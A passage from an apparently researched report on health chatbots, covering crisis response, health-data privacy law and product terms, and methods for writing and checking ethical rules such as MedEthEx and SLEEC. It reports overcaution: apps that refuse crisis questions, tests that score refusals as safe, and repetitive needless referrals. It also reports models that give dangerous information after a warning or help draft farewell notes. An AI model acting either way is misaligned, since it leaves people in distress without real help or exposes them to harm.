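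A direct answer is sometimes the right one. When a user said she was having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, direct answers mostly encouraged her to get help and told her how. Grok's app never answered this question directly, while the same model did every time through the API. A test that counts refusals as safe would therefore score the app higher, even though it gave less help.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from five models, all released by late 2025, to about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets. Another model graded the replies against a protocol that clinicians and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write. GPT-5 nano gave the fewest harmful replies (0.26%) and Grok 4 Fast the most (2.79%). GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout fell in between, all below 1%. These averages understate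 how often the models gave harmful replies to people in crisis, because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. On messages about self-harm alone, Grok's rate was 17.5%.

The grader was GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models under test. It does not seem to have been biased toward its own replies, which it gave the lowest average score. All five models had trouble when users asked for dangerous information without saying that they were in distress. Some gave a warning and then provided the information anyway. A rule that checks only for cautionary words would miss this, so a rule should check separately for the referral and for the harmful content.

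The triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to the 988 crisis line. The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only his thoughts, but in none when his message also included normal blood results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. If a layer extracted the disclosure as a separate fact, its rules would not let a blood test cancel it, though other details in the message could still cause the extractor to miss the disclosure.

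Longer conversations bring other problems. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 of them with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

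### Numbers that do not work

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None met their criteria for an adequate response, and 14 failed even a relaxed version of them. The most common mistake was giving a wrong emergency number. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps listed US numbers when the user gave no location, and that only slightly more than half gave the right local number once told the country. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also received mostly US contacts, although they tested outside the United States.

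All these replies would satisfy a rule that only requires "a crisis resource". The operator should keep a list of services with their countries, languages and opening hours, and the layer should insert the number from that list instead of letting the model write it. If the user's location is unknown, the assistant can ask for it and show an international directory in the meantime.

Some places have no services for the assistant to list. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. They suggest having chatbots help users recall or write a crisis plan and get through the next hour or day. Some ethicists propose letting users add trusted relatives as contacts, according to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*. For a physical emergency far from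 a hospital, the assistant could ask who can drive, then give first-aid instructions for the journey.

### Crisis-protocol laws

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect users' suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line or text service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. All twelve companion-bot laws require some form of crisis detection, including the five that will cover general chatbots from 2027. A Michigan bill listed by the Future of Privacy Forum has passed one chamber and would restrict what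 chatbots may show to minors, but it does not appear to require harm detection.

The California and New York laws impose only the third of the four duties. An operator can comply by showing a notice that lists a crisis line number, and neither law requires a live handover or mentions heart attacks. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis notices they issued. That count will rise if a bot shows the notice to everyone who mentions feeling low, and it doesn't measure whether anybody called. A more useful measure would be how often a sample of users in danger got a working crisis line number in the next reply.

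A hospital's discharge agent would probably fall outside both laws, although its patients may be at higher risk than most users of a companion app.

### When the user refuses

Adults with capacity may refuse care. A good clinician asks why when a patient refuses to go to hospital, and an assistant can do the same, because the reason may be something it can help with, such as the cost of an ambulance or a child asleep upstairs. If the user still refuses, the assistant should explain the danger plainly, tell her which changes mean she must call emergency services, and keep talking with her. Ending the conversation would leave her alone with the problem and teach her to say less next time.

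Refusing a crisis line is different, since a suicidal person's judgement may be impaired and she may change her mind within the hour. She may also have called before and had a bad experience. A rule could keep the number available without forcing it into every reply:

*If the user discloses a risk of self-harm, the reply must give a crisis line, unless she has already declined one in this conversation, the number is still on her screen, and her later messages show no new danger.*

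The "unless" clause is a defeater with three conditions. The first is usually easy to extract, and the layer can determine the second from its own records. The third requires a judgement about risk, and under a fail-closed policy any doubt would mean including the number again.

It is unclear whether repeated referrals drive people away. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that formulaic replies may discourage people from seeking help again, but they did not test this on users. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, which suggests that caution may be replacing useful help. The Sona trial is mildly reassuring because 48 of the 56 people in the April group whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with the bot after the alert. But they had joined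 a study, and an alert followed by a phone call is different from repeatedly reading the same referral message.

Unnecessary referrals are a problem for physical illness too. In the ChatGPT Health test, 13 of 16 responses advised a patient with a mild viral sore throat and no test results to see a clinician. Someone who gets that advice for every sore throat has less reason to take it seriously when she has chest pain. Because few users are in crisis at any moment, even an accurate crisis detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

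### Alerting a third party without consent

The four professional codes that Pillay combines require therapists to protect client information unless there is an ethical or legal justification for disclosing it, and to explain the limits of confidentiality to clients. The argument for letting an assistant break confidentiality in similar circumstances is that death is irreversible and a breach of privacy usually does less harm.

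One case in the Sona trial led to a police welfare check. The participant had triggered an alert at the start and never responded. Thirty days later the participant triggered another, ignored the phone but answered text messages, and described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The participant declined a safety assessment and a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact named at enrolment and then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When police visited, the participant denied any intention of suicide, received information about local services and stayed at home.

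We cannot tell whether the visit prevented a death, but it depended on clinicians' judgement. Clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts in that phase of the trial. In 30 the person screened negative, and in 40 they reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts. Only this case was acute. Software that called the police at every alert would have sent officers to dozens of people in no immediate danger. Such visits can be frightening and sometimes dangerous, and the emergency contact may be the person the user is afraid of. People who expect the police may also stop telling the assistant how they feel.

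An assistant should therefore never alert an outsider by itself. It should pass the case to a trained person, who may alert someone if the user describes a present intention and a plan, declines other help, and seems likely to act before anyone can dissuade her. The trained person should normally tell the user first. OpenAI follows part of this approach for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, because human reviewers look at signs of acute distress before the company notifies the parent. Most adults who use a general chatbot have no such arrangement.

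Advance consent makes the decision easier. Sona told its users that a clinician might call, but the call still surprised some of them. One participant was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly. Another suggested warning people about the call on a separate sign-up page, outside the terms of service. The same page could ask for a trusted contact and let the user say when the service may use it. A welfare check also requires a name and an address, so an operator that wants to be able to send help must collect them from all its users, though very few will ever need help.

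## What may it do with the health information users give it?

A woman writes to a health assistant, "I'm eight weeks pregnant. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The assistant needs to know she is pregnant because the advice on ibuprofen is different in pregnancy. After the reply, the operator still has that information, perhaps before her partner or her employer does. It could mention her pregnancy in later conversations, show the information to a reviewer, train a model on it, use it to sell advertising, pass it to a clinic or give it to the police. She has not said which of these uses she would accept, and has probably never thought about most of them.

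### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers the most useful account of what this woman would expect. In 2004 she proposed that privacy is "contextual integrity", meaning that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. She describes each flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes. When a woman tells her midwife about a pregnancy, the terms are confidentiality. The midwife may tell a laboratory that needs to know to interpret a blood test. If she tells the woman's employer, the same information goes to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms, and almost everyone would call this a violation.

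Accounts that equate privacy with secrecy or consent fit people's judgments less well. If privacy meant secrecy, the woman would have lost it as soon as she told anyone. American courts have often reasoned this way about information that people hand to companies, though the Supreme Court set a limit in 2018 for phone location records. But people tell a midwife, a sister and a pharmacist without supposing that everyone else may now know. If privacy depended only on consent, an operator could do anything it had listed in its terms of service, while the midwife would need fresh permission for every blood test. Most people would object to the operator doing this, but not to the midwife proceeding without asking each time. In surveys that Nissenbaum published with Kirsten Martin in 2016, people judged the sharing of the same information differently depending on who received it and how they used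 it. Consent still matters in Nissenbaum's account, but as one of several possible terms for a flow of information.

The main criticism of Nissenbaum's account is that it relies on existing norms, and a new setting may have none. People use a chatbot partly as a clinic, partly as a search engine and partly as a diary, which all have different norms. Existing norms can also be bad. If enough apps sold health data, people would come to expect it, and the sales might then seem acceptable under the account. Nissenbaum replies that established norms are only presumed acceptable, and that we should also ask whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting and whom it harms. This is a good reply, though people who disagree about the purposes will still disagree about which flows are acceptable.

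The purpose of a health conversation is fairly clear, because the woman wants to look after herself. If medical ethics should apply to chatbots, as Fournier-Tombs and McHardy argue, then operators should probably start from the norms of a clinic. Sometimes they should be stricter. A clinic keeps notes for years because its staff will treat the patient again, but a chatbot that answers one question about ibuprofen has no such reason to keep the conversation.

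### Where the pregnancy may go

The assistant may use what she tells it to answer her question, since that is why she shared it. If she has connected her records, it may look there too, but only for what bears on the question. Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* describes how Claude can read records through HealthEx, a service that gathers them from a patient's providers, and says that Claude retrieves only what it needs for the question. A question about back pain in pregnancy would not normally require her psychiatric history.

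**Memory** across sessions is harder. The assistant has good reason to remember a user's pregnancy, as a good family doctor would from one visit to the next. It may mention the pregnancy where it matters for her care, but should not bring it up when she is planning a work trip with a colleague looking at her screen. If she miscarries, she must be able to delete it from the assistant's memory easily, because a cheerful question about the baby a month later would be cruel.

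But strict separation can be dangerous too. If she asks in an ordinary chat about isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, an assistant that keeps information about her pregnancy in a sealed health space might not warn her. It can avoid both problems by asking everyone who wants the drug whether they might be pregnant, which reveals nothing about her.

Hospitals let staff read case notes to check the quality of care, and those staff owe patients the same confidentiality that doctors do. **Human review** of chatbot conversations should follow this norm. Reviewers should see messages without the user's name unless they need to contact the user, and the operator should tell users plainly that people may read their chats, since many probably don't expect this.

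**Model training** mostly benefits other people. The opt-in norm for research makes sense here too, because a user can't take her information back afterwards. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that a deleted chat will not be used in future training but stays in models the company has already trained. Removing her name reduces the risk, but a long conversation about her health, job and family may still identify her.

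**Advertising** based on a user's condition tries to influence her for someone else's profit, which no norm of care permits. A ban has to cover what the assistant infers as well as what she tells it, because questions about folic acid and morning sickness reveal a pregnancy she never mentioned.

**Sharing with a clinic** usually fits the norms of care, but the user should decide when to share. A pregnant user may want to tell her midwife in person, or may be considering an abortion. An ethical layer could apply this rule: *if a tool call would send health information to a recipient whom the user has not approved in this conversation, block the call and ask the user.* Anthropic similarly requires users to consent to each of the other connected services in a conversation that discusses HealthEx records.

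**Legal demands** override a user's wishes, so the norm can only limit the harm. The operator should insist on a valid order, hand over as little as the order allows, and tell the user unless the law forbids it. In 2022, Meta responded to a warrant by giving Nebraska police a teenager's private messages with her mother about abortion pills. The mother later went to prison. Deleting a chat does not always erase it. In May 2025, a federal court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order remained in force until September. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to disclose data on a "good faith belief" that a legal obligation requires it, which leaves more discretion than a rule limited to valid orders would.

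### Which laws protect the message

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to certain organisations, not to health information in general. It covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, providers that bill electronically, and vendors that handle patient data for any of these. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* cites the US health department on this point and notes that a consumer app is not automatically covered.

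If a woman tells her hospital's own assistant that she is pregnant, HIPAA applies, and the vendor must sign a contract requiring it to protect the data. HIPAA usually does not cover what she tells a consumer chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the company offers no such contract for that product and directs hospitals to a separate product. Even her hospital records generally lose HIPAA's protection once she has them sent to a consumer app.

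The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health information regardless of who holds it. It forbids companies to process health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exception for medical care requires a professional with a duty of secrecy, so a consumer chatbot would normally need the user's explicit consent. Consent to use the data to answer a question does not cover using it for training. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that even an order for non-prescription medicine from an online pharmacy counts as health data.

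Li argues in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* that the GDPR suits static, traceable records and conflicts with AI that learns continuously. This overstates the conflict, because most chatbots learn only in separate training runs, but erasing one person's data from a trained model is still very hard.

Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health data that HIPAA leaves out. A company needs a person's consent to collect or share such data beyond what the requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. The Act covers inferred health data and expressly includes data about reproductive health.

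The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has brought cases against several health apps. In 2021 it settled with Flo, a period tracker. The FTC alleged that Flo had promised to keep health data private but sent Facebook, Google and others coded signals that revealed when a user was pregnant. In August 2025 a California jury found Meta liable for collecting that data. In 2023 the prescription-discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, and the counselling service BetterHelp $7.8 million, after the FTC accused them of sharing users' health information with advertising platforms. The FTC's cases relied heavily on broken promises, so a company that promises little is harder to pursue, although the agency can also challenge a practice as unfair.

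| Law | Does it cover a message to a consumer chatbot? | What must the company do before a new use? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Usually not | Get written authorisation for most uses beyond treatment, payment and running the service | The health department and state attorneys general |
| GDPR | Yes, if the company offers the service in the EU | Usually get explicit consent for that purpose | Data-protection authorities and individuals |
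| My Health My Data Act | Yes, for people in Washington | Get consent, or a signed authorisation for a sale | The state attorney general and individuals |
| FTC Act | Yes, for most companies | Keep its promises and avoid unfair practices | The FTC |

Of these, the GDPR and the Washington law come closest to contextual integrity, because both tie the use of information to the purpose for which the person gave it. But both also allow most other uses with consent, so their protection depends on users reading what they agree to.

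### The 2026 bill on selling health data

In June 2026, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would ban data brokers from selling health and location data. The bill defines health data to include "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system", and it specifically mentions pregnancy and miscarriage. A violation could cost up to 15% of the parent company's revenue over the previous year, and individuals could sue. The sponsors point to brokers who sold the location data of people visiting abortion clinics (Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*).

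The bill forbids brokers, companies that sell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned, from selling health data. It also forbids anyone else from supplying brokers with it. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the bill more broadly, as a ban on selling what people enter into AI systems. Under the bill's text, a chatbot company could apparently still use the woman's message for its own advertising, or sell it directly to a retailer that is not a broker.

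Neither version has become law. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Warren's Senate version, introduced on July 13, went to the Commerce Committee, according to U.S. Congress records. At the end of August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the Senate bill as in committee. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will very probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

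Another bill has advanced further. Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* reports that in August a Senate committee approved a rewritten Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would direct the health department to regulate how much patient information companies may use to train AI. The committee removed a requirement for health apps to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data. That notice would have been easy to give and would have corrected the common belief that HIPAA does protect it.

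### What the products promise

Because the United States has so little law on this, a user's protection depends largely on the operator's own terms. In *About Copilot Health*, Microsoft promises the clearest separation of health information for Copilot Health, then a preview for adult US subscribers.

| | Health in ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Not on synced records, but possibly on chats that refer to them, unless the user opts out | Never on chats that use HealthEx; on other chats if the user allows it | Not on anything the user shares |
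| Retention | Synced data for up to 30 days after disconnection; chats until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat; up to five years without identifying details if she allows training | Chats for 18 months by default; connected records not stored |
| Separation | Any chat can use the records, and chats about them can create memories | Memory designed not to reuse sensitive health data | Stored apart from other Copilot chats and not shared with them |

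OpenAI has weakened its terms. In January 2026, it promised that it would not train its models on conversations in ChatGPT Health and that health memories would never be used in other chats. When it later let users bring their records into any chat, it dropped both promises for the new version. Earlier health chats stay in a separate project with its own memory. Users can set up a similar project for new chats, but they have to know that the terms have changed and find the setting.

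The promises also depend on how the information reached the company. If the pregnancy is in the woman's synced medical record, OpenAI promises not to train on the record or use it to target advertising. If she types "I'm eight weeks pregnant" in a conversation, the health notice contains no such promise about advertising. When OpenAI announced advertising in January, it said it would keep ads away from health topics, but this limits where ads appear, not necessarily what information the company uses to choose them.

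Anthropic's firmest promise similarly covers chats that use connected records. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) reports the same promise for Apple Health data. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* also permits the company to use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop and improve its services. The company's promise about memory is vague as well, because Claude is still supposed to keep in mind the user's "areas of concern", which could easily include a pregnancy.

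The woman would care who learns of her pregnancy and what they do with that information, not whether it came from a hospital portal or she typed it herself. A better promise would therefore cover it in both cases. A company could object that it would then have to recognise health information in ordinary chats, which is difficult. Microsoft avoids this by protecting everything in one space, but a user who asks her question in ordinary Copilot doesn't get that protection.

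### Deleting data and keeping audit logs

Auditors need records to check whether an assistant meets its other duties. For example, they have to see both a suicidal user's message and the next reply to check whether the user got a working crisis number. Chan and colleagues found Tessa's harmful praise because they could read the transcripts. But a hacker can steal a stored transcript, and a court can demand it. If the operator deletes everything immediately, the pregnant woman is protected from both, but nobody can later show that the assistant told her ibuprofen was safe.

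In the EU, the GDPR lets a company keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires, but the AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

Model companies and their business customers had a similar dispute in 2026, mainly over misuse such as hacking. Many businesses had "zero data retention", under which the model company stores none of their prompts or replies. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from June 9 it would keep all prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days. It said it would then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. Businesses objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

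In August, OpenAI proposed a way to monitor conversations without its staff being able to read them. The system, called Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across a customer's related conversations, which stay on the customer's own systems or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

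Checks across conversations would be valuable in health care. A user might ask on Monday how much paracetamol is dangerous, on Tuesday how soon it acts, and on Wednesday how to write a will, and only the three questions together would suggest a suicide plan. But The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which most people use for health questions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception to zero retention for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law.

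A simpler approach is to keep the verdict and delete the text. Under its HIPAA terms, OpenAI may keep safety labels indefinitely if they contain no customer content. An ethical layer could likewise record that version 3 of the medication rule blocked a reply at 14:02. This would show how often the rule blocks a reply, but not whether it was right to. Nor would it help find harmful replies that the layer wrongly let through, because they look the same in the log as harmless ones. The labels can also be sensitive, since "user is pregnant" is health data even without her message.

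The operator of a health assistant therefore needs to keep some text, but not all of it for long. It could keep conversations for 30 days, have clinicians check a random sample with the names removed, and then delete the text but keep the clinicians' verdicts. It could keep a conversation longer if it led to a crisis alert or a complaint. Anthropic already does this with some consumer chats. When its systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

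Thirty days would often be too short for the pregnant woman, because harm from bad advice might not appear until months later. The operator could offer her a copy of the conversation with a digital signature that proves nobody has altered it. She would have the evidence if she needed it, and the operator could delete its own copy. But she would have to keep hers safe from anyone who might search her phone.

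## How are ethical principles turned into precise rules?

A rule against giving doses serves a single duty, so its author mainly has to decide what counts as a dose. A rule for a patient who refuses a helpful treatment is harder to write, because respecting her choice may harm her. To write rules for such conflicts, some researchers collect ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and have a program infer the rule behind them. Others ask clinicians, lawyers and ethicists to write the rules, then use software to look for mistakes.

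### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, an early program they built to advise health workers on one dilemma. When a competent adult rejects a treatment the worker recommended, the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

The team had first written a utilitarian program, Jeremy, which added up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would probably cause. Such a sum can justify violating one person's rights to benefit others, so they turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. With MedEthEx, the team tried to replace that intuition with a procedure.

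The program scores both actions on three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. Trying again scores −1 in both cases. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it with enough understanding and without outside pressure or inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

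In one case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The scores are:

| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

The ethicists judged that trying again was the right action. The program received four cases with verdicts like this one as right examples, and the same four with the actions swapped as wrong examples. It then used inductive logic programming to search for logical rules that fit all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. It found four conditions, and it chooses one action over another if the differences between their scores meet at least one condition.

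| Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | What the condition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | At least +3 | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | Accepts a less autonomous refusal when little is at stake |
| At least +1 | Any | At least −2 | Tries again when accepting would do harm |
| Any | At least +3 | At least −2 | Tries again when a large benefit is at stake |

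For the cancer patient, trying again meets the condition about harm, since +2 is above +1 and −2 is just high enough. To test the opposite action, we reverse the signs to get −2, −2 and +2, which meet none of the four conditions. The program therefore recommends trying again.

Giving each duty a positive weight and adding up the scores cannot reproduce all the verdicts. In another training case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The right answer is to accept his refusal, which scores +3 on autonomy and −4 on each of the other two duties relative to the alternative. A weighted sum gives that answer only if three times the weight of autonomy exceeds four times the combined weight of the other two duties. But the cancer case requires that combined weight to exceed the weight of autonomy, so no positive weights satisfy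 both conditions. The ethicists were treating full autonomy as decisive, however much harm would follow.

This is a neat result, but the dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. The learned principle recommends accepting in 11 of them and trying again in seven, so a short table could give the same answers. The verdicts came from two ethicists' published views and the project's own ethicist, and the program can learn only where such people agree. Somebody also has to make the hardest judgement before the program starts, by deciding whether the cancer patient is in denial or doesn't want to discuss his death, and entering +1 or +2 accordingly.

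The Andersons later used the same principle in EthEl, a program that reminds older patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take, and does the same for the lost benefit. Over time, the program raises the score for reminding the patient, and reminds her once the principle favours it. If she ignores the reminders, it eventually notifies the doctor. An ignored dose of insulin would lead to a notification much sooner than an ignored vitamin pill, which seems right. But the design treats notifying the doctor as equivalent to reminding the patient again, even though telling somebody else affects her privacy, which none of the three scores measures.

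*Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a successor that covers a range of dilemmas in medical institutions. It learned from clinical cases and uses fuzzy cognitive maps, networks in which factors strengthen or weaken one another by degrees. Its developers also found the medical principles difficult to put into measurable form.

### A monitor that learns rules for dialogue

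In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues applied similar methods to chat. Their monitor is a separate layer that checks whether a customer-service agent, human or software, follows the company's code of conduct. One component copies the agent's reply, another translates it into logical facts, and another applies the rules. The monitor alerts the agent to a violation but does not block the reply.

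The rules are in answer set programming, a logic language in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of information. In the main example, a customer asks about the features of a product and the agent answers that it is environmentally friendly. The monitor applies this rule:

`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

Under this rule, a statement is unethical if it is an answer and a sensitive slogan, and nothing shows that it is relevant. The developers had already listed "environmentally friendly" as a sensitive slogan. The monitor had no information about relevance, so it treated the slogan as irrelevant and reported a violation. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the violation no longer follows. In classical logic, adding a fact can never remove a conclusion. Health rules need to allow conclusions to be withdrawn, for instance when the dose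 in a reply turns out only to repeat the one on the packet.

The example also shows how much depends on the facts. Many people would call the answer relevant, because the customer asked about features and being environmentally friendly is arguably one.

When no rule covers a reply, a human expert labels it ethical or unethical and the monitor derives a new rule. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, show how this works with a series of replies about products:

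1. The expert labels as unethical an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical.
2. The expert accepts an answer that has evidence behind it. The program narrows its rule to answers without supporting evidence.
3. The expert labels as unethical an answer that customers will become fat without the product. The facts record that it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, but the rule does not change.
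4. The expert accepts an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. The program adds a second rule, under which any answer that spreads a false belief is unethical.

Each rule is easy to read and trace back to the cases behind it. But the trainers also wanted the chatbot to learn not to manipulate customers through fear, and after these four cases, neither rule would stop an answer that frightens a customer with a true, well-supported statement.

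A learner of this kind is also limited to the conditions its developers provide. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care-home resident asks a robot to bring her another resident's insulin. From six labelled cases, the robot learns that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless that person is known not to be diabetic. This is a sensible default, but it lets the robot take insulin without asking from anyone known not to be diabetic. More cases would not help, because diabetes was the only condition the learner could use to tell them apart.

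Dyoub and colleagues tested their monitor on only "a very small set of examples", and they report no error rates. Their translator handles only simple sentences. They explain that labelled cases are scarce, partly because privacy makes real ones hard to obtain. Their work shows that the mechanism runs, but does not measure how many bad replies it would catch in a real conversation.

### The SLEEC method

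In the SLEEC ("social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural") method, people write the rules instead of having a program learn them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) divide the method into five stages in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, using the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home.

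In the first stage, the developers list the system's capabilities, meaning what it can perceive and do. Some capabilities raise ethical questions. For example, a camera raises questions about privacy. Others are needed to meet an ethical duty. If the robot can notice that someone is unwell, it should also be able to call for help. The list separates events, such as a fall, from measures the robot can check when needed, such as whether the user agrees to a call.

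The second stage produces the rules. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, users and others choose the principles that matter, such as autonomy, and look for a measurable proxy for each one. The robot's proxy for autonomy is whether the user assents when it asks her. Much of a principle's meaning can be lost at this step. MedEthEx distinguished between a fully autonomous refusal and a confused one, but this proxy treats every "no" alike, even though the robot's users have cognitive impairments.

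The group then writes rules of the form "when this happens, do that within a given number of minutes, unless some condition holds, in which case do something else". The "unless" clauses are called defeaters. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "unless" is easy to misread. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not mean that she misses it when she is in Rome, because she might join remotely. They therefore translate "A unless B, in which case C" as two statements, "if B is false, then A" and "if B is true, then C". Similarly, "block a reply that gives a dose unless it repeats the label" does not oblige the layer to send every reply that repeats the label, because another rule may still block it.

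A rule can have several defeaters, or "unless" clauses. In the method's standard example, a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If she is highly distressed, it opens them even if she is undressed. When more than one defeater applies, the last one takes precedence. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) keeps this order for enforcing the rules on a running system.

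In the third stage, software **checks the rules** for four kinds of mistake. All four can easily occur in a health assistant's rules.

| Mistake | Meaning | Example for a health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, obeying one rule means breaking another | One rule requires a crisis line in the next reply, and another forbids repeating a service that the user has declined |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow anything new | One rule blocks all doses, and another blocks doses above the safe maximum |
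| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still do something harmful | A rule about doses lets through "stop taking your sertraline" |
| Over-restriction | The system cannot do something it needs to do without breaking a rule | A ban on individual advice stops the assistant from sending a user to hospital |

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates a whole set of rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that reveal these mistakes. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, used an early version, which found 40 problems in the 233 rules they wrote. In a later test, participants understood and fixed problems faster with a new version that hid irrelevant details. That test had only four participants, and they used the old and new versions on different cases.

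A rate of one problem in six is a good reason to run such checks on any health assistant's rules. The software can detect rules that are insufficient or over-restrictive only if someone has specified which behaviours are harmful and which are necessary. It also cannot determine whether a consistent set of rules is good.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Two of the care robot's rules look reasonable when read separately. In slightly plainer words than the original, they are:

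*When the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.*

*When the user is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, then do not call for 4 minutes.*

Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three in their text. The calculations below use four.

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and immediately refuses help. The robot must not call before 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break one of the rules. The same is true of any alarm up to 12:02, because the deadline falls within the ban. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the deadline is 12:05, and the robot can call between 12:04 and 12:05. The conflict period is the length of the ban minus the time allowed for the call, or 4 − 2 = 2 minutes. With a three-minute ban, it would be one minute. Calinescu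 and colleagues describe a conflict for any alarm within three minutes of the fall, which is too long for either version.

They fix this by shortening the ban to one minute. Since the robot has two minutes to respond to an alarm, a ban that begins before the alarm always ends in time for the call.

The fall rule has a worse fault, which occurs even without smoke. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the condition "she does not assent" is true and the ban on calling applies. When the ban ends, nothing in the rule requires the robot to call, so the person who most needs help may never get it. The checking software classes this as over-restriction, because calling for an unconscious user is one of the robot's purposes.

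The ban should apply only to someone who is able to answer and refuses, so the rule needs a second fact, whether the user is responsive. With both repairs it becomes:

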